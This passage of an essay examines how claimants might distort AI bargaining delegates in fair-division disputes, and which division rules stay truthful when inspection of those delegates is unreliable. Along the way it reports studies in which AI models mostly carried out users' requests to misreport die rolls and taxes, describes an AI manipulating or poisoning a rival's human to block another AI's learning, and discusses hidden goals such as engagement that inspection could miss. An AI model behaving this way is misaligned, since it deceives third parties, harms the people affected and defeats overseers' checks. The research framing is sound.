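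*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* considers a first player who also knows something the second doesn't. This is closer to Ana's position, because Ben doesn't know her true figure. He can't be certain which delegate she will send, so he learns something even from a blurred reading of 41. A mediator therefore shouldn't count on imperfect inspection tools to discourage distortion. If Ben is going to be faithful anyway, Ana's distortion can work even if he never reads her delegate, since adjusted winner acts on the values the delegate holds.

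### Do people cheat more through AI delegates?

All this assumes people would be willing to build such delegates. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested something similar in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by overstating their rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they could control in one of three ways.

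| Who reported the rolls, and how people controlled it | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 95% |
| A machine, following a rule they wrote for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data they chose | about 50% |
| A machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost the same. Together the two experiments had about 1,400 participants, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid telling an explicit lie but are more comfortable giving a machine a vague instruction that leads it to lie.

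The dial is the study's closest match to a distorted delegate, because it changes the machine's goal instead of telling it what to say. In a supplementary study, people chose among ready-made agents after seeing each agent's past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This suggests that a market in bargaining delegates would reward developers who distort their products' values to suit buyers.

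The experiments are a limited guide to land disputes. Nobody could earn more than 60 cents, no one inspected the machines, and only the experimenter lost money. In a later experiment, people had to declare income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They meant to declare 82.9% of their income through machines and 85.0% through human agents, a much smaller difference. In the die-rolling version with written instructions, about a quarter of requests were dishonest, and Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference between requests to machines and to people.

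The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die-rolling task and 60% in the tax task. These models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions worked best at stopping them. But it wouldn't stop a distorted delegate, because such a delegate reports its own values accurately.

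*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews more encouraging experiments on delegation in general, in which autonomous but constrained agents helped groups cooperate. Delegating seems to have worked as a commitment, since people couldn't abandon their plan mid-game when another player annoyed them. Choosing an agent from a fixed set was the most beneficial arrangement in one of the models it discusses. But commitment can help people stick to unreasonable demands as well as keep promises, so a lot depends on which delegates they can choose from.

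### Checking where the values came from

Ben could ask to see Ana's instructions to her delegate as well as the delegate itself. That would expose an instruction such as "X is worth 70 to me, but value it at 41". If he also had a record of every earlier version of the delegate, he could detect one that rewrote itself after she told it the true value. Neither check would help if Ana wrote 41 from the start. Building the delegate together wouldn't help either, because she would still supply the figure for X.

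Even so, the form of the instructions may matter. Participants in the die-rolling experiments were much more honest when they had to write out an explicit rule than when they turned a dial. A mediator could therefore ask Ana to state in figures what each region is worth to her, and refuse delegates she has given a general instruction to do well. About a quarter of people cheated even with explicit rules, so this would reduce distortion but leave much of it.

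A neutral party could instead work out both claimants' values and build both delegates. Ana would then have to mislead the neutral party, which is harder than typing in a false number. If the neutral party learned from choices she made before the dispute, she would have had to act against her own interests for months or years to mislead it. If it gave her new choices, some would need real consequences. In the earlier example, a 22% chance of having to live with her choice of region deterred her from claiming 41. Without such consequences, a neutral party that copies whatever she shows it would be another literal delegate.

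Neutral elicitation also lets Ben gain by interfering with what Ana's delegate learns. If it overestimated how much she likes X, learning 80 instead of 70, he would get 66.7 points instead of 63.6. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describes this danger for AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. In one example, two people prefer different mixtures of two vaccine types, and each has an AI that will make vaccines for them. One AI can poison the other person so that the rival AI gets no feedback and never learns what to make.

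Ward points out that if an observer knows only that someone might be manipulating Ana in an arbitrary way, her behaviour may reveal nothing about her preferences, even if nobody is manipulating her. The proposed solution is for AI systems to assume that different people's values are similar, so that each system would rather learn from the other person than manipulate them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is temporary at best, because a system that has learned all it can no longer has a reason to leave the other person alone. The assumption also seems a poor one for fair division, since Ana and Ben can each get more than 50 points only because they want different things.

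### Committing before anyone knows the rival

Exchanging fingerprints before either side shows its delegate doesn't help if Ana already knows Ben's preferences, so the timing that matters is when she learns them.

Suppose Ana has to commit knowing nothing about Ben, and thinks his figure for X is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If she expects his delegate to be faithful, her best distortion is to lower her own figure from 70 to 63, which gains her about 0.6 points on average. With any larger distortion, the added losses when she loses X would outweigh the added gains when she keeps it. Ben, if he knew equally little about her, would raise his figure from 40 to about 43. If both did this, Ana would get 66.0 points and Ben 62.3, so even two distorted delegates would produce a division close to the honest one.

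This protection disappears quickly as she learns more. If she knows only that Ben's figure is between 20 and 60, a delegate that holds 60 is nearly certain to win X and gains her about 4.5 points on average. Neighbours and former spouses usually know at least that much about each other.

Early commitment is therefore most promising for people who can foresee a division before they know who else will be involved or what the others will want. Business partners could each file a fingerprint of their valuation when they found a company, although they would need a way to update it that doesn't let them distort it.

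### Mediating the choice of delegate

Even if nobody can tell whether a delegate is distorted, a mediator can try to influence which delegates people send. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that choosing an AI agent is itself a game, played before the agents interact. Their mediator can forbid some agents, pay people to use others, or recommend a combination in which nobody gains by switching agents.

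One test of this used data from language models that had bargained with each other in many simulated markets. Two people each pick one of 13 models to bargain for them. Without intervention, they settle on a pair of models that together earn 0.073 on the benchmark's scale. When a mediator allows only models from one provider's family, the total rises by about 11%. This works only if the mediator also bans one particular model from that family, because otherwise the two people could settle on a pair that earns less than the original one. When the mediator instead recommends pairs of models and gives vouchers to people who follow the recommendation, the total rises by about 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original total.

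These choices were about which model bargains best rather than what it values, but all three methods have a counterpart for Ana and Ben. A ban would work like a hard cap. If no delegate for Ana could value X below 60, she could gain at most 6.4 points by distorting it. But a claimant whose true figure was 45 would then get 45 points, less than a proportional share, instead of 52.2, because the ban would rule out her honest delegate. Payments have the same problem, since a mediator who can't recognise a distorted delegate doesn't know whom to pay.

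Recommendations suit a game of chicken better, because the main danger there is that both claimants send distorted delegates. The mediator could toss a coin to choose whether Ana or Ben is told to send a distorted delegate, and tell the other to send a faithful one. Neither would gain by disobeying if they expected the other to obey. Ana would average 62.6 points and Ben 60.8, only slightly less than if both sent faithful delegates.

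The mediator wouldn't need to know anyone's true values to do this, though Ana and Ben would need to know each other's. This is an odd service for a mediator to offer, since it permits one side to take advantage of the other and relies on chance to make up for it. If they face each other only once, whoever loses the toss gets barely more than an equal split.

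## Which preferences can no inspection settle?

So far we have assumed that X is worth exactly 70 points to Ana and that the only difficulty is finding this out. But some preferences may have no exact value, or several values may fit the evidence equally well. The obstacle is practical if better tools or more time would remove it, and one of principle if an inspector who knew everything about a claimant's behaviour, brain or code would still have to add an assumption.

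### Behaviour that fits more than one set of values

Suppose a mediator has watched Ana choose between the two regions many times, and she always picks X. To infer that she values X more, the mediator has to assume something about how she turns values into choices, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call that process her *planner*, and very different values can fit the same behaviour if the planners differ too.

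| What X and Y are worth to Ana | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | Takes the region she values more | X |
| 30 and 70 | Takes the region she values less, by mistake | X |
| 50 and 50 | Takes X out of habit, whatever she values | X |

Further questions can rule out some explanations of Ana's choices, but not all of them. If the mediator offers her either X or both regions and she takes both, that rules out the second row, since someone who always takes the less valuable option would take X alone. But her choices still fit a woman who hates owning land, hates X more than Y, and always takes what she hates most. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values.

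Nobody would seriously suspect Ana of this, but a milder version is realistic. Suppose she chooses as though X were worth 70 points, partly because her family has always farmed there. Her choices are the same whether that attachment is part of what she values, in which case 70 is the right figure, or a bias, in which case the right figure might be 60. If it is 60, using 70 in adjusted winner would leave her with 54.5 points instead of 60.

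Armstrong and Mindermann show that Ana's preferences can't be identified by taking the simplest explanation of her behaviour, which is how scientists often decide between explanations that fit equally well. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and "she does this out of habit" contains almost nothing more, so it is among the shortest. The explanation with reversed values and a reversed planner adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is about as short. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the one from habit, since it has to state how strong each of her biases is. That last claim is a conjecture, and the other results assume a programming language that has short expressions for simple operations such as adding a minus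 sign.

Because people often agree when they judge each other's preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Scoring the whole resource at 100 points already assumes that Ana wants land. The obstacle exists in principle, but a mediator can get past it by stating the assumptions openly and applying the same ones to both sides.

Choices can be ambiguous even when people are rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without further assumptions, choices don't reveal a unique combination of what someone wants, what they believe and how heavily they discount the future. Ana might choose Y because she likes it, because she expects a new road there, or because it will pay off sooner. Knowing one of these makes the others easier to find. In tennis, for example, researchers can assume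 that a server wants to win the game, which helps them work out what the server believes. An inspector can't make the same kind of assumption about Ana, because the inspection is meant to find out what she wants.

### What looking inside adds

Inspecting an AI delegate's internals can rule out some of these explanations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict which tasks two open-weight models would choose. For one of them, Gemma-3-27B, the probe's scores on new tasks correlated at 0.87 with utilities fitted to the model's choices. The researchers then altered Gemma's internal activity as it chose between two tasks, raising the quantity the probe measures for one task and lowering it for the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the raised task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the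 direction, it chose that task about 1% of the time.

This is better evidence than a matching prediction, because it shows that the quantity affects the choice. A system that took X out of habit, whatever it valued, wouldn't respond this way.

The inspector still has to decide whether to call the quantity a liking for X, an attachment that Ana would disown, or a belief about the soil. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones, so it may pick up something broader than the model's preferences.

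Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal workings can objectively determine a system's goal. One of their reasons is that goals can be described more or less finely. A mouse running towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, if X is the only land beside the river, a delegate might value X itself or any land beside the river. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also argues that many attributions of beliefs can give identical predictions, and that there may be no fact about which is right.

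Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier reading their raw weights could identify the task no better than chance. This result provides little evidence about probes like the one used on Gemma, which read a model's activity while it considers the options. The argument about fineness is stronger, but it doesn't affect Ana and Ben unless the regions change, because X gets 70 points under both descriptions of the delegate. If the mediator redrew the boundary so that the river ran through Y, the two descriptions would assign different points to the regions.

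Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, conclude that methods for identifying a model's beliefs and desires from its internals are too fragile to be used on their own. If the delegate is only a short program with a table of values, such methods are unnecessary, and the ambiguity is in what Ana prefers, since her choices or instructions produced the table.

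### Comparing how much two people want something

A utility function has no natural unit. If Ben's figures were 80 and 120 instead of 40 and 60, he would make exactly the same choices, even between gambles, so his behaviour can't show whether he wants Y more than Ana wants X. Access to an AI delegate's code doesn't settle this either. If the delegate takes whichever option has the highest internal score, an engineer could double every score without changing its choices.

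Proportional and envy-free division don't need a common unit, because each claimant compares parts of the resource only by their own valuation. If Ben doubles his figures, a share worth 60 out of 100 to him becomes worth 120 out of 200, which is still more than half. Maximum Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit either. Doubling Ben's figures doubles the product of the claimants' values for every division, so the same division has the highest product. Adjusted winner gives each side the same percentage of its own total, and a percentage doesn't depend on the unit.

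A rule that maximises total welfare does depend on the unit, because it adds Ana's figures to Ben's. On the 100-point scale, it gives X to Ana and Y to Ben. If Ben's figures are rescaled to 80 and 120, it gives him both X and Y, because his figure for each is now higher than Ana's.

Putting everyone on the same scale doesn't solve this, because there is more than one way to do it. Suppose two other claimants divide three fields. The first values them at 36, 64 and 0, and the second at 34, 33 and 33. If each person's values must total 100, the first claimant gets the first field, by 36 to 34. If each person's favourite field is set at 100 instead, the first field is worth about 56 to the first claimant and 100 to the second, so the second gets it. Money could also serve as the scale, but a rich claimant may offer more for land that matters less to her.

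This obstacle is one of principle, at least if preferences are all there is to compare. Someone who thinks welfare consists of happiness might hope to measure happiness directly. But Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that even two people who want to maximise total happiness would have to agree on what happiness is and which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently. A rule that doesn't need the comparison is safer.

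### Values that may not exist until someone asks

Ana knows X and Y well. If she and Ben were dividing distant galaxies, or rights to a technology nobody had used, she might have no valuation until a mediator asked for one, and her answer might depend on how the mediator asked. Even people's valuations of familiar things can depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods such as wine and chocolate, and another in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

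In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation and Environmental Public Goods*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) looked for such values in the brain. Thirty people viewed snack foods, consumer goods, daily activities and proposed environmental policies in a brain scanner. Afterwards they bid real money for the snacks, chose between the consumer goods, rated how pleasant the activities were, and said whether they would accept various increases in their utility bills to pay for each policy.

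For the snacks, goods and activities, the values people gave tracked activity in two brain areas that earlier studies had linked to value, but for the environmental proposals they didn't. People's answers about the proposals were still consistent. They changed little when the researchers repeated the questions, and when 15 participants later chose between the proposals and bid on them, their choices and bids closely matched their earlier answers.

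One explanation is that people had no value for a proposal in mind, worked one out when asked, and then stuck to it. This fits the finding that some participants' stated values tracked responses in another brain area, which researchers associate with cognitive control and with changing decision strategies. But the study could have missed a weaker signal, because it used only six proposals and showed each one in the scanner for two seconds at a time. Participants also didn't have to pay for the proposals, but that can't be the whole reason, because nothing depended on their activity ratings and those still tracked responses in the usual areas.

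Repeated answers therefore don't prove that a claimant had a preference before the first question. The study also gives a reason not to use brain activity as a common unit of value. People put higher dollar values on the proposals than on snacks, but the proposals produced less activity in the two value areas.

If Ana has no valuation of a galaxy, even a perfect scan or probe could not find one. The brain-scan mechanism for public goods avoided this problem only because the researchers assigned participants their values.

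Sometimes an answer exists but past behaviour doesn't reveal it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that always does what it expects to work best and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in familiar settings. Even then, someone who has watched it in those settings can often predict only roughly what it will do in a new one.

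In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Observers know how each treatment has worked so far. Then some patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might expect the second treatment to do up to 0.8 better than the first for these patients, or up to 0.4 worse. Everything the observers have seen is consistent with both, so they can't rule out either choice.

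This obstacle is practical, because an inspector who could read the AI's model of the world would have the answer. Ana's delegate might likewise have a definite view about a galaxy, even if its record with farmland doesn't reveal that view. If neither Ana nor her delegate has a definite view, a mediator could divide each galaxy equally, which requires no valuations, or wait until the claimants know more about the galaxies.

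### Present wishes or considered ones?

Ana may have a firm preference today that she would give up after more thought. Suppose X is worth 70 points to her now, but she would settle on 50 after a year of reflection. If adjusted winner uses 70, she gets 91% of X. That share is worth 63.6 points to her today but only 45.5 by her considered values, which is less than a proportional share. If the rule uses 50, she gets all of X and 9% of Y, and Ben drops from 63.6 points to 54.5, so Ben has an interest in the mediator using Ana's current valuation.

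In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how AI systems behave when they look past people's present wishes. They borrow two terms from political theory. An AI "delegate" mirrors what a person says they want, while a "trustee" judges what would be good for them. Ana's AI could act as either.

The researchers had a model write biographies of 100 fictional American voters, and then had four models vote on policies on the voters' behalf. In the delegate condition, a model predicted how the voter would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well off the voter would be under each outcome, and the researchers varied the weight given to the long term.

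Trustees that focused on the long term moved towards the experts on questions where experts agree, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%. On contested questions, they moved towards the model's own opinions, and support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Across the contested questions, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default view for 63% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee. The other three models shifted by 11 to 15 percentage points.

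No real person reflected on anything in this experiment, so it can't show whether the trustees predicted what people would conclude. The models are also old. But the experiment illustrates a danger for fair division. If Ana and Ben both used the same model as a trustee, it might pull both of their valuations towards its own. They would then seem to want the same things, and most of the gain from giving each of them what they like more would disappear.

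Better models might remove that bias, which is a practical problem, but choosing how to reflect is a matter of principle. As Forethought explains, someone has to decide how much weight to give first intuitions, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the result may move from the person's starting views. Different choices can lead to different conclusions without anyone making a mistake.

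People may also reject the preferences they would reach through reflection. In one of Forethought's examples, you want to buy your partner a birthday present but suspect that after years of ethical reflection you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above anyone else's. Many people would buy the present anyway.

Present wishes seem the better default, since Ana at least recognises them as hers. If claimants want the check to use the values they would hold after reflection, they should choose the method of reflection before they know who their rival is. Otherwise Ana could pick whichever method moves her figure closest to Ben's.

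### Whose preferences does the inspector read?

A language model can play many characters, or *personas*, which can want different things. When Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an evil character, their probe scored harmful tasks higher than harmless ones, the reverse of its scores for the usual helpful assistant. The two personas' fitted utilities correlated at −0.15. A probe trained on the assistant still weakly predicted the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. The personas seem to share some of the mechanisms behind their preferences, but the researchers found no clear evidence of a single set of preferences underlying all of them.

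For a delegate that acts for a person, this is a practical problem. Ana's preferences are the ones that count, and Ben has to make sure that the persona he inspected is the one that bargains. A proof of inference that covers both the prompt and the weights would solve most of this problem.

Inspection is harder when the claimant is itself an AI system, because it may be unclear where the system's goals lie. Anthropic's 2026 post on the persona selection model describes a range of views. At one end, the underlying model is an agent with its own goals and plays the assistant as an actor plays a part. At the other, the model is more like an operating system, and only the personas running on it have goals. On views in between, a simple mechanism chooses which persona appears. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch personas until one succeeds, even though no persona wants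 engagement. An inspector who read only the assistant's preferences would miss the goal of engagement.

Philosophers also disagree about what would hold such preferences. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) regard a similar view as one of three strong candidates in *Where is the Mind?*, and the other two involve personas. Jonathan Birch thinks the characters people talk to are only projections in the user's mind. Keeling and Street (2026) dispute this in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

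How many claimants a model counts as could change how much everyone gets. Suppose Ana and one AI model are dividing computing time, and each is entitled to a proportional share, so Ana is guaranteed 50 points. If the model counts as three claimants because it runs three personas with different preferences, there are four claimants and her guarantee falls to 25. A new persona may need only a new prompt, so a model's owner could create as many claimants as they liked.

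Inspection can't determine how many claimants there are, but the parties can agree on a number. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons, such as having an identifiable "individual" to sanction if an AI breaks a contract. Ana and the model's owner could agree to treat one model with one prompt and one memory as the claimant. That settles who is bound by the division, but may not settle who ought to benefit.

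### How many questions does a division need?

One reply to all these doubts is that a division may need only a few comparisons, not a whole utility function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that researchers who infer goals from behaviour can often ignore what they can't identify, because every goal that fits the data works equally well for their purpose. The ambiguity becomes a problem when they use the inferred goal for something else.

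The number of questions a mediator must ask depends on the division rule. In cut-and-choose, the cutter finds a point where the two pieces are worth the same to her, and the chooser takes one. If the mediator asks only "which of these would you rather have?", seven questions are enough to locate the cut to the nearest 1% of the resource, since each answer halves the remaining range. The chooser answers one more. Adjusted winner requires one number from each side if there are two regions, and 19 from each side if there are twenty. Each is a whole number from 0 to 100, which also takes seven questions to find.

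| What the mediator finds out | Questions for two regions | Questions for twenty regions |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for cut-and-choose | 8 | 8 |
| Enough for adjusted winner | 14 | 266 |
| Both sides' values for every combination of regions | 28 | about 14.7 million |

The reply is right that neither rule needs most of a full utility function. Ben can divide farmland with Ana without knowing what she thinks of galaxies, and neither rule requires comparing how intensely they want things. The questions in cut-and-choose are also easier, because they are about two pieces of land, whereas finding a number for adjusted winner means offering gambles or something similar. The middle row of the table assumes that no region is worth more when combined with another.

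But asking so little has drawbacks. If Ana cuts honestly and divides only X, she gets 50 points and Ben gets 71.4. Each answer also matters more, so a claimant can gain more by lying. If Ana knows Ben's values, she can cut so that he barely prefers a piece containing 83.4% of Y, which leaves her with all of X and the rest of Y. This gives her 75 points, 25 more than an honest cut. Under adjusted winner, she can gain at most 11.2 points by lying.

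A short list of questions doesn't help either when the difficulty affects every answer. Suppose Ana puts a galaxy X at 70 points when the mediator asks in one way and at 45 when they ask in another. If Ben's figures are still 40 and 60, adjusted winner gives her 91% of X in the first case, and all of X plus 13% of Y in the second. A mediator who asks only once won't notice the inconsistency. Even a single question requires deciding whether to ask for Ana's present wishes or her considered ones and, if the claimant is a language model, which persona should answer.

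## Which division rules work when checks are only partly reliable?

A mediator can use a check that is often but not always right and still protect honest claimants from its mistakes. The simplest way is to run a fair rule on the reports, but split everything equally if the check flags anyone. An honest claimant then gets at least a proportional share, however bad the check is. Other rules also keep lying unprofitable when the check fails, but most of them give up more when it works.

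### Treating the inspection as a prediction

Some rules use a prediction of what claimants want. They are designed to produce a good division when the prediction is right and a tolerable one when it is wrong, and to ensure that claimants can't gain by misreporting in either case. An inspection report could serve as the prediction.

Cohen, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Plant-and-Steal*, designed such a rule for two claimants and items that nobody can split. It needs only a predicted ranking of the items for each claimant, which should be easier to get right than a number like 70. To use it for Ana and Ben, suppose a surveyor cuts each region into ten plots of equal value. An X plot is worth 7 points to Ana and 4 to Ben, and a Y plot is worth 3 to Ana and 6 to Ben. The rule has three steps:

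1. The mediator deals out the plots by turns. On each turn, a claimant gets the remaining plot that ranks highest in their predicted ranking.
2. The mediator "plants" each claimant's predicted favourite from their own pile in the other's pile.
3. Each claimant "steals" one plot from the other's pile, choosing the one they like best according to their own report.

If both predictions are right, Ana's first pile is all of X and Ben's is all of Y. One plot from each pile changes sides, and its owner takes it back. Ana ends with 70 points and Ben with 60, the same as under maximum Nash welfare.

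The rule is truthful because Ana's report affects only which plot she steals, and she chooses from a pile that doesn't depend on her report. If Ana is wrongly predicted to prefer Y, she gets 54 points and Ben gets 52. If both predicted rankings are backwards, she gets 38 and he gets 44. The third step limits the harm from wrong predictions because each claimant ends up with one of their two favourite items. If either of Ana's two favourites is in Ben's pile, she can take one. If both are in hers, he can take only one.

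The formal guarantees use the *maximin share*. With two claimants, Ana's maximin share is the most she could be sure of getting if she split the items into two bundles and Ben chose first. Here, each claimant's share is 50 points. If the rankings are correct, Plant-and-Steal gives each claimant at least half of their maximin share. If the rankings are wrong and there are 20 items, it guarantees only a tenth. This is weak, but without a prediction, no deterministic truthful rule that hands out all 20 items can guarantee both claimants more.

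In a variant, the second claimant takes two items on each turn. This raises the guarantee with correct rankings to two-thirds and lowers the guarantee with incorrect rankings to one-thirteenth. In the original version, the possible loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of pairs of items that the prediction puts in the wrong order, so four times as many errors roughly double the possible loss. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if a rule guarantees anything when the prediction is wrong, it can't guarantee more than five-sixths even with a perfect prediction of everything.

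All this assumes that claimants can't influence the prediction. Suppose Ana values a piano at 40, a car at 35, a desk at 15 and a clock at 10, while Ben values the car at 40, the desk at 30, the clock at 20 and the piano at 10. If Ana goes first and the prediction is accurate, she gets the piano and the desk, worth 55 points to her. If her delegate appears to prefer the car to the piano, she gets both the car and the piano, worth 75, and Ben's share falls from 60 points to 50.

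When the prediction comes from inspecting a delegate that Ana built, she can gain by distorting the delegate, even under a rule that gives her no reason to misreport. Not every distortion would help her, since she would lose 16 points in the example with plots if the delegate valued X at 41. But a mediator would do better to base the prediction on choices she made before the dispute.

### A lottery that needs no prediction

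Randomization can replace the prediction. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) studies rules under which a lie may help in a particular draw but never on average. Its rule for two claimants guarantees each at least two-thirds of their maximin share in every draw, the same fraction that the better version of Plant-and-Steal guarantees when its predictions are right.

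Their general approach starts from simple truthful rules. Ana could pick one item and leave Ben the rest, or Ben could pick one and leave her the rest. Neither can gain by lying under either rule, so neither can gain by lying when a coin toss decides which rule to use. But the toss might leave Ana with a single item, so the mediator chooses randomly among fairer divisions while keeping each claimant's chance of getting each item the same. In the piano example, Ana would always get the piano and Ben the car, and the original toss would decide who gets both the desk and the clock. The mediator can instead give each of them one of those two items and toss a coin to decide who gets which, so that Ana always has 50 or 55 points.

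*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* extends the idea to any number of claimants and guarantees each at least one-sixth of their maximin share in every draw.

A rule with a good guarantee can still give poor typical results. With the 20 plots, the coin toss gives Ana an average of 52 points and Ben 51, because their reports affect just one plot each. Plant-and-Steal gives them 70 and 60 if the predictions are right, so an inspection that usually gets the rankings right is still worth having. The lottery is also truthful only for claimants who care about their average result.

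Most other recent work on fair division with predictions is about goods that arrive one at a time rather than lying. *Online EFX Allocations with Predictions* (2025) finds that even in this setting, predictions have to be very accurate to guarantee approximate fairness. *Online Fair Division with Frequency Predictions* (2026) studies predictions that give the values of the goods but not their order of arrival.

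### Binding claimants to what they report

Another approach holds claimants to their reports, so the mediator doesn't need to know whether a report is true. Suppose a town is choosing sites for clinics and asks residents where they live. A resident may give a false address to get a clinic closer to home. Under a *winner-imposing* rule, anyone whose reported address is chosen as a clinic site has to use that clinic, while everyone else uses the nearest one. A resident whose false address is chosen therefore has to travel there for care.

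*A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) reports that Fotakis and Tzamos proved one randomised rule of this kind truthful. With k clinics, the rule keeps total travel to at most 4k times the minimum. The survey notes that the rule penalises a resident for lying only if the lie has worked.

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) call this kind of restriction *imposition* in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each jobseeker will join whichever of the two they prefer. If the government picks the pair with the highest total value, some people will falsely rank their second choice last to help their first.

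The proposed rule usually picks a pair of programmes by a lottery that favours better pairs but gives each person very little influence over the result. Occasionally, it picks a pair without using the reports and assigns everyone to whichever of the two they claimed to prefer. Someone who lied about their second choice may then have to attend their third.

Suppose a person's three choices are worth 3, 2 and 1 to them, and a lie in the usual lottery can gain them at most 0.006. In the occasional draw, each pair comes up a third of the time, and the lie loses them 1 if the pair is their second and third choices. The occasional draw therefore has to happen just under 2% of the time to offset the gain from lying. In larger groups each person has less influence, so the draw can be rarer. Ana and Ben have far too much influence for it to be this rare.

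Binding Ana to her report also doesn't hurt her, because the share she wins by reporting 41 is worth 74.8 points to her however she won it. Binding would help if her report determined how she had to use the land. For example, if she claimed that Y was valuable to her as an orchard, the mediator could require her to plant one there.

Otherwise the mediator has to add a stage in which a false report gets her something she doesn't want, such as sometimes giving her the whole region she claimed to prefer. By the earlier calculation for letting her choose a region, this would have to happen about 22% of the time to deter her from reporting 41, and it would not deter her from reporting 51.

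### Throwing part of the resource away

With no usable check, a mediator can make lying unprofitable by discarding some of what each claimant wins. The rule that gave Ana and Ben 42 points each comes from Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, who call it *partial allocation*. It works for any number of claimants:

1. Find the division with the largest product of reported values.
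2. For each claimant, find the division that would have the largest product if that claimant were absent.
3. Let each claimant keep only a fraction of their share from the first step. The fraction is the product of the others' values in the first division, divided by the product of their values in the second.

A claimant keeps less the more their presence reduces what the others get. Each keeps at least half of their Nash share from the first step when there are two claimants, at least 44% when there are three, and at least 1/e (about 36.8%) however many there are. The worst case is a single field that everyone wants. With two claimants, each would get a quarter of it, and the mediator would discard the other half.

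Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can guarantee two claimants more than 75% of their Nash shares, and this limit falls towards 50% as the number of claimants grows.

For Ana and Ben, partial allocation is worse than splitting each region equally. It beats an equal split only if the product of their Nash values, here 4,200, is above 5,000. If Ana valued X at 90 and Ben valued Y at 90, partial allocation would give each 81.

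A mediator could therefore calculate both results and use the better one. When there are two claimants, each rule gives them equal points, so they agree on which result is better and have no reason to lie about it. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes a two-claimant rule from Cole and colleagues that combines partial allocation with another rule in this way.

Bei and colleagues show that a mediator can also discard less if it lets claimants gain a limited amount by lying. One way is to let each claimant keep the square root of the usual fraction. Ana then keeps 77% of X instead of 60%, and Ben keeps 84% of Y instead of 70%, so Ana gets 54.2 points and Ben gets 50.2. Ana can no longer gain by lying if Ben is honest. If Ana is honest, Ben's best lie is to report 60 for X, which gains him 0.7 points.

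If Ben would forfeit everything when caught, a check with no false alarms could deter that lie by catching it 2% of the time. So discarding a little land can make up for a very weak check. But Ana and Ben would end up only slightly better off than with an equal split, so this is worth doing mainly for claimants whose tastes differ more.

These results depend on the regions being fixed. Bei and colleagues find that partial allocation is no longer truthful if claimants can misreport where regions begin and end. In some cases, a lie raises a claimant's value by about 44%.

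### Auditing at random

Economists first studied audits in settings where money can change hands, but *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a single prize that claimants can neither share nor pay for. A mediator wants to give the prize where it does the most good, and can pay to check whether any claimant's report is true. The best rules are based on choosing one favoured claimant and a threshold in advance. If everyone else reports a value below the threshold, the favoured claimant gets the prize and the mediator checks nobody. Otherwise, the mediator checks the highest report and awards that claimant the prize only if the report is true.

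The favoured claimant has no reason to lie. If the other claimants are all below the threshold, the favoured claimant's report doesn't matter, and if one of them is above the threshold, a false winning report would fail the check. Anyone else who wins by exaggerating also fails the check. However, the favoured claimant sometimes gets the prize when someone else should have. The argument depends on the check making no errors.

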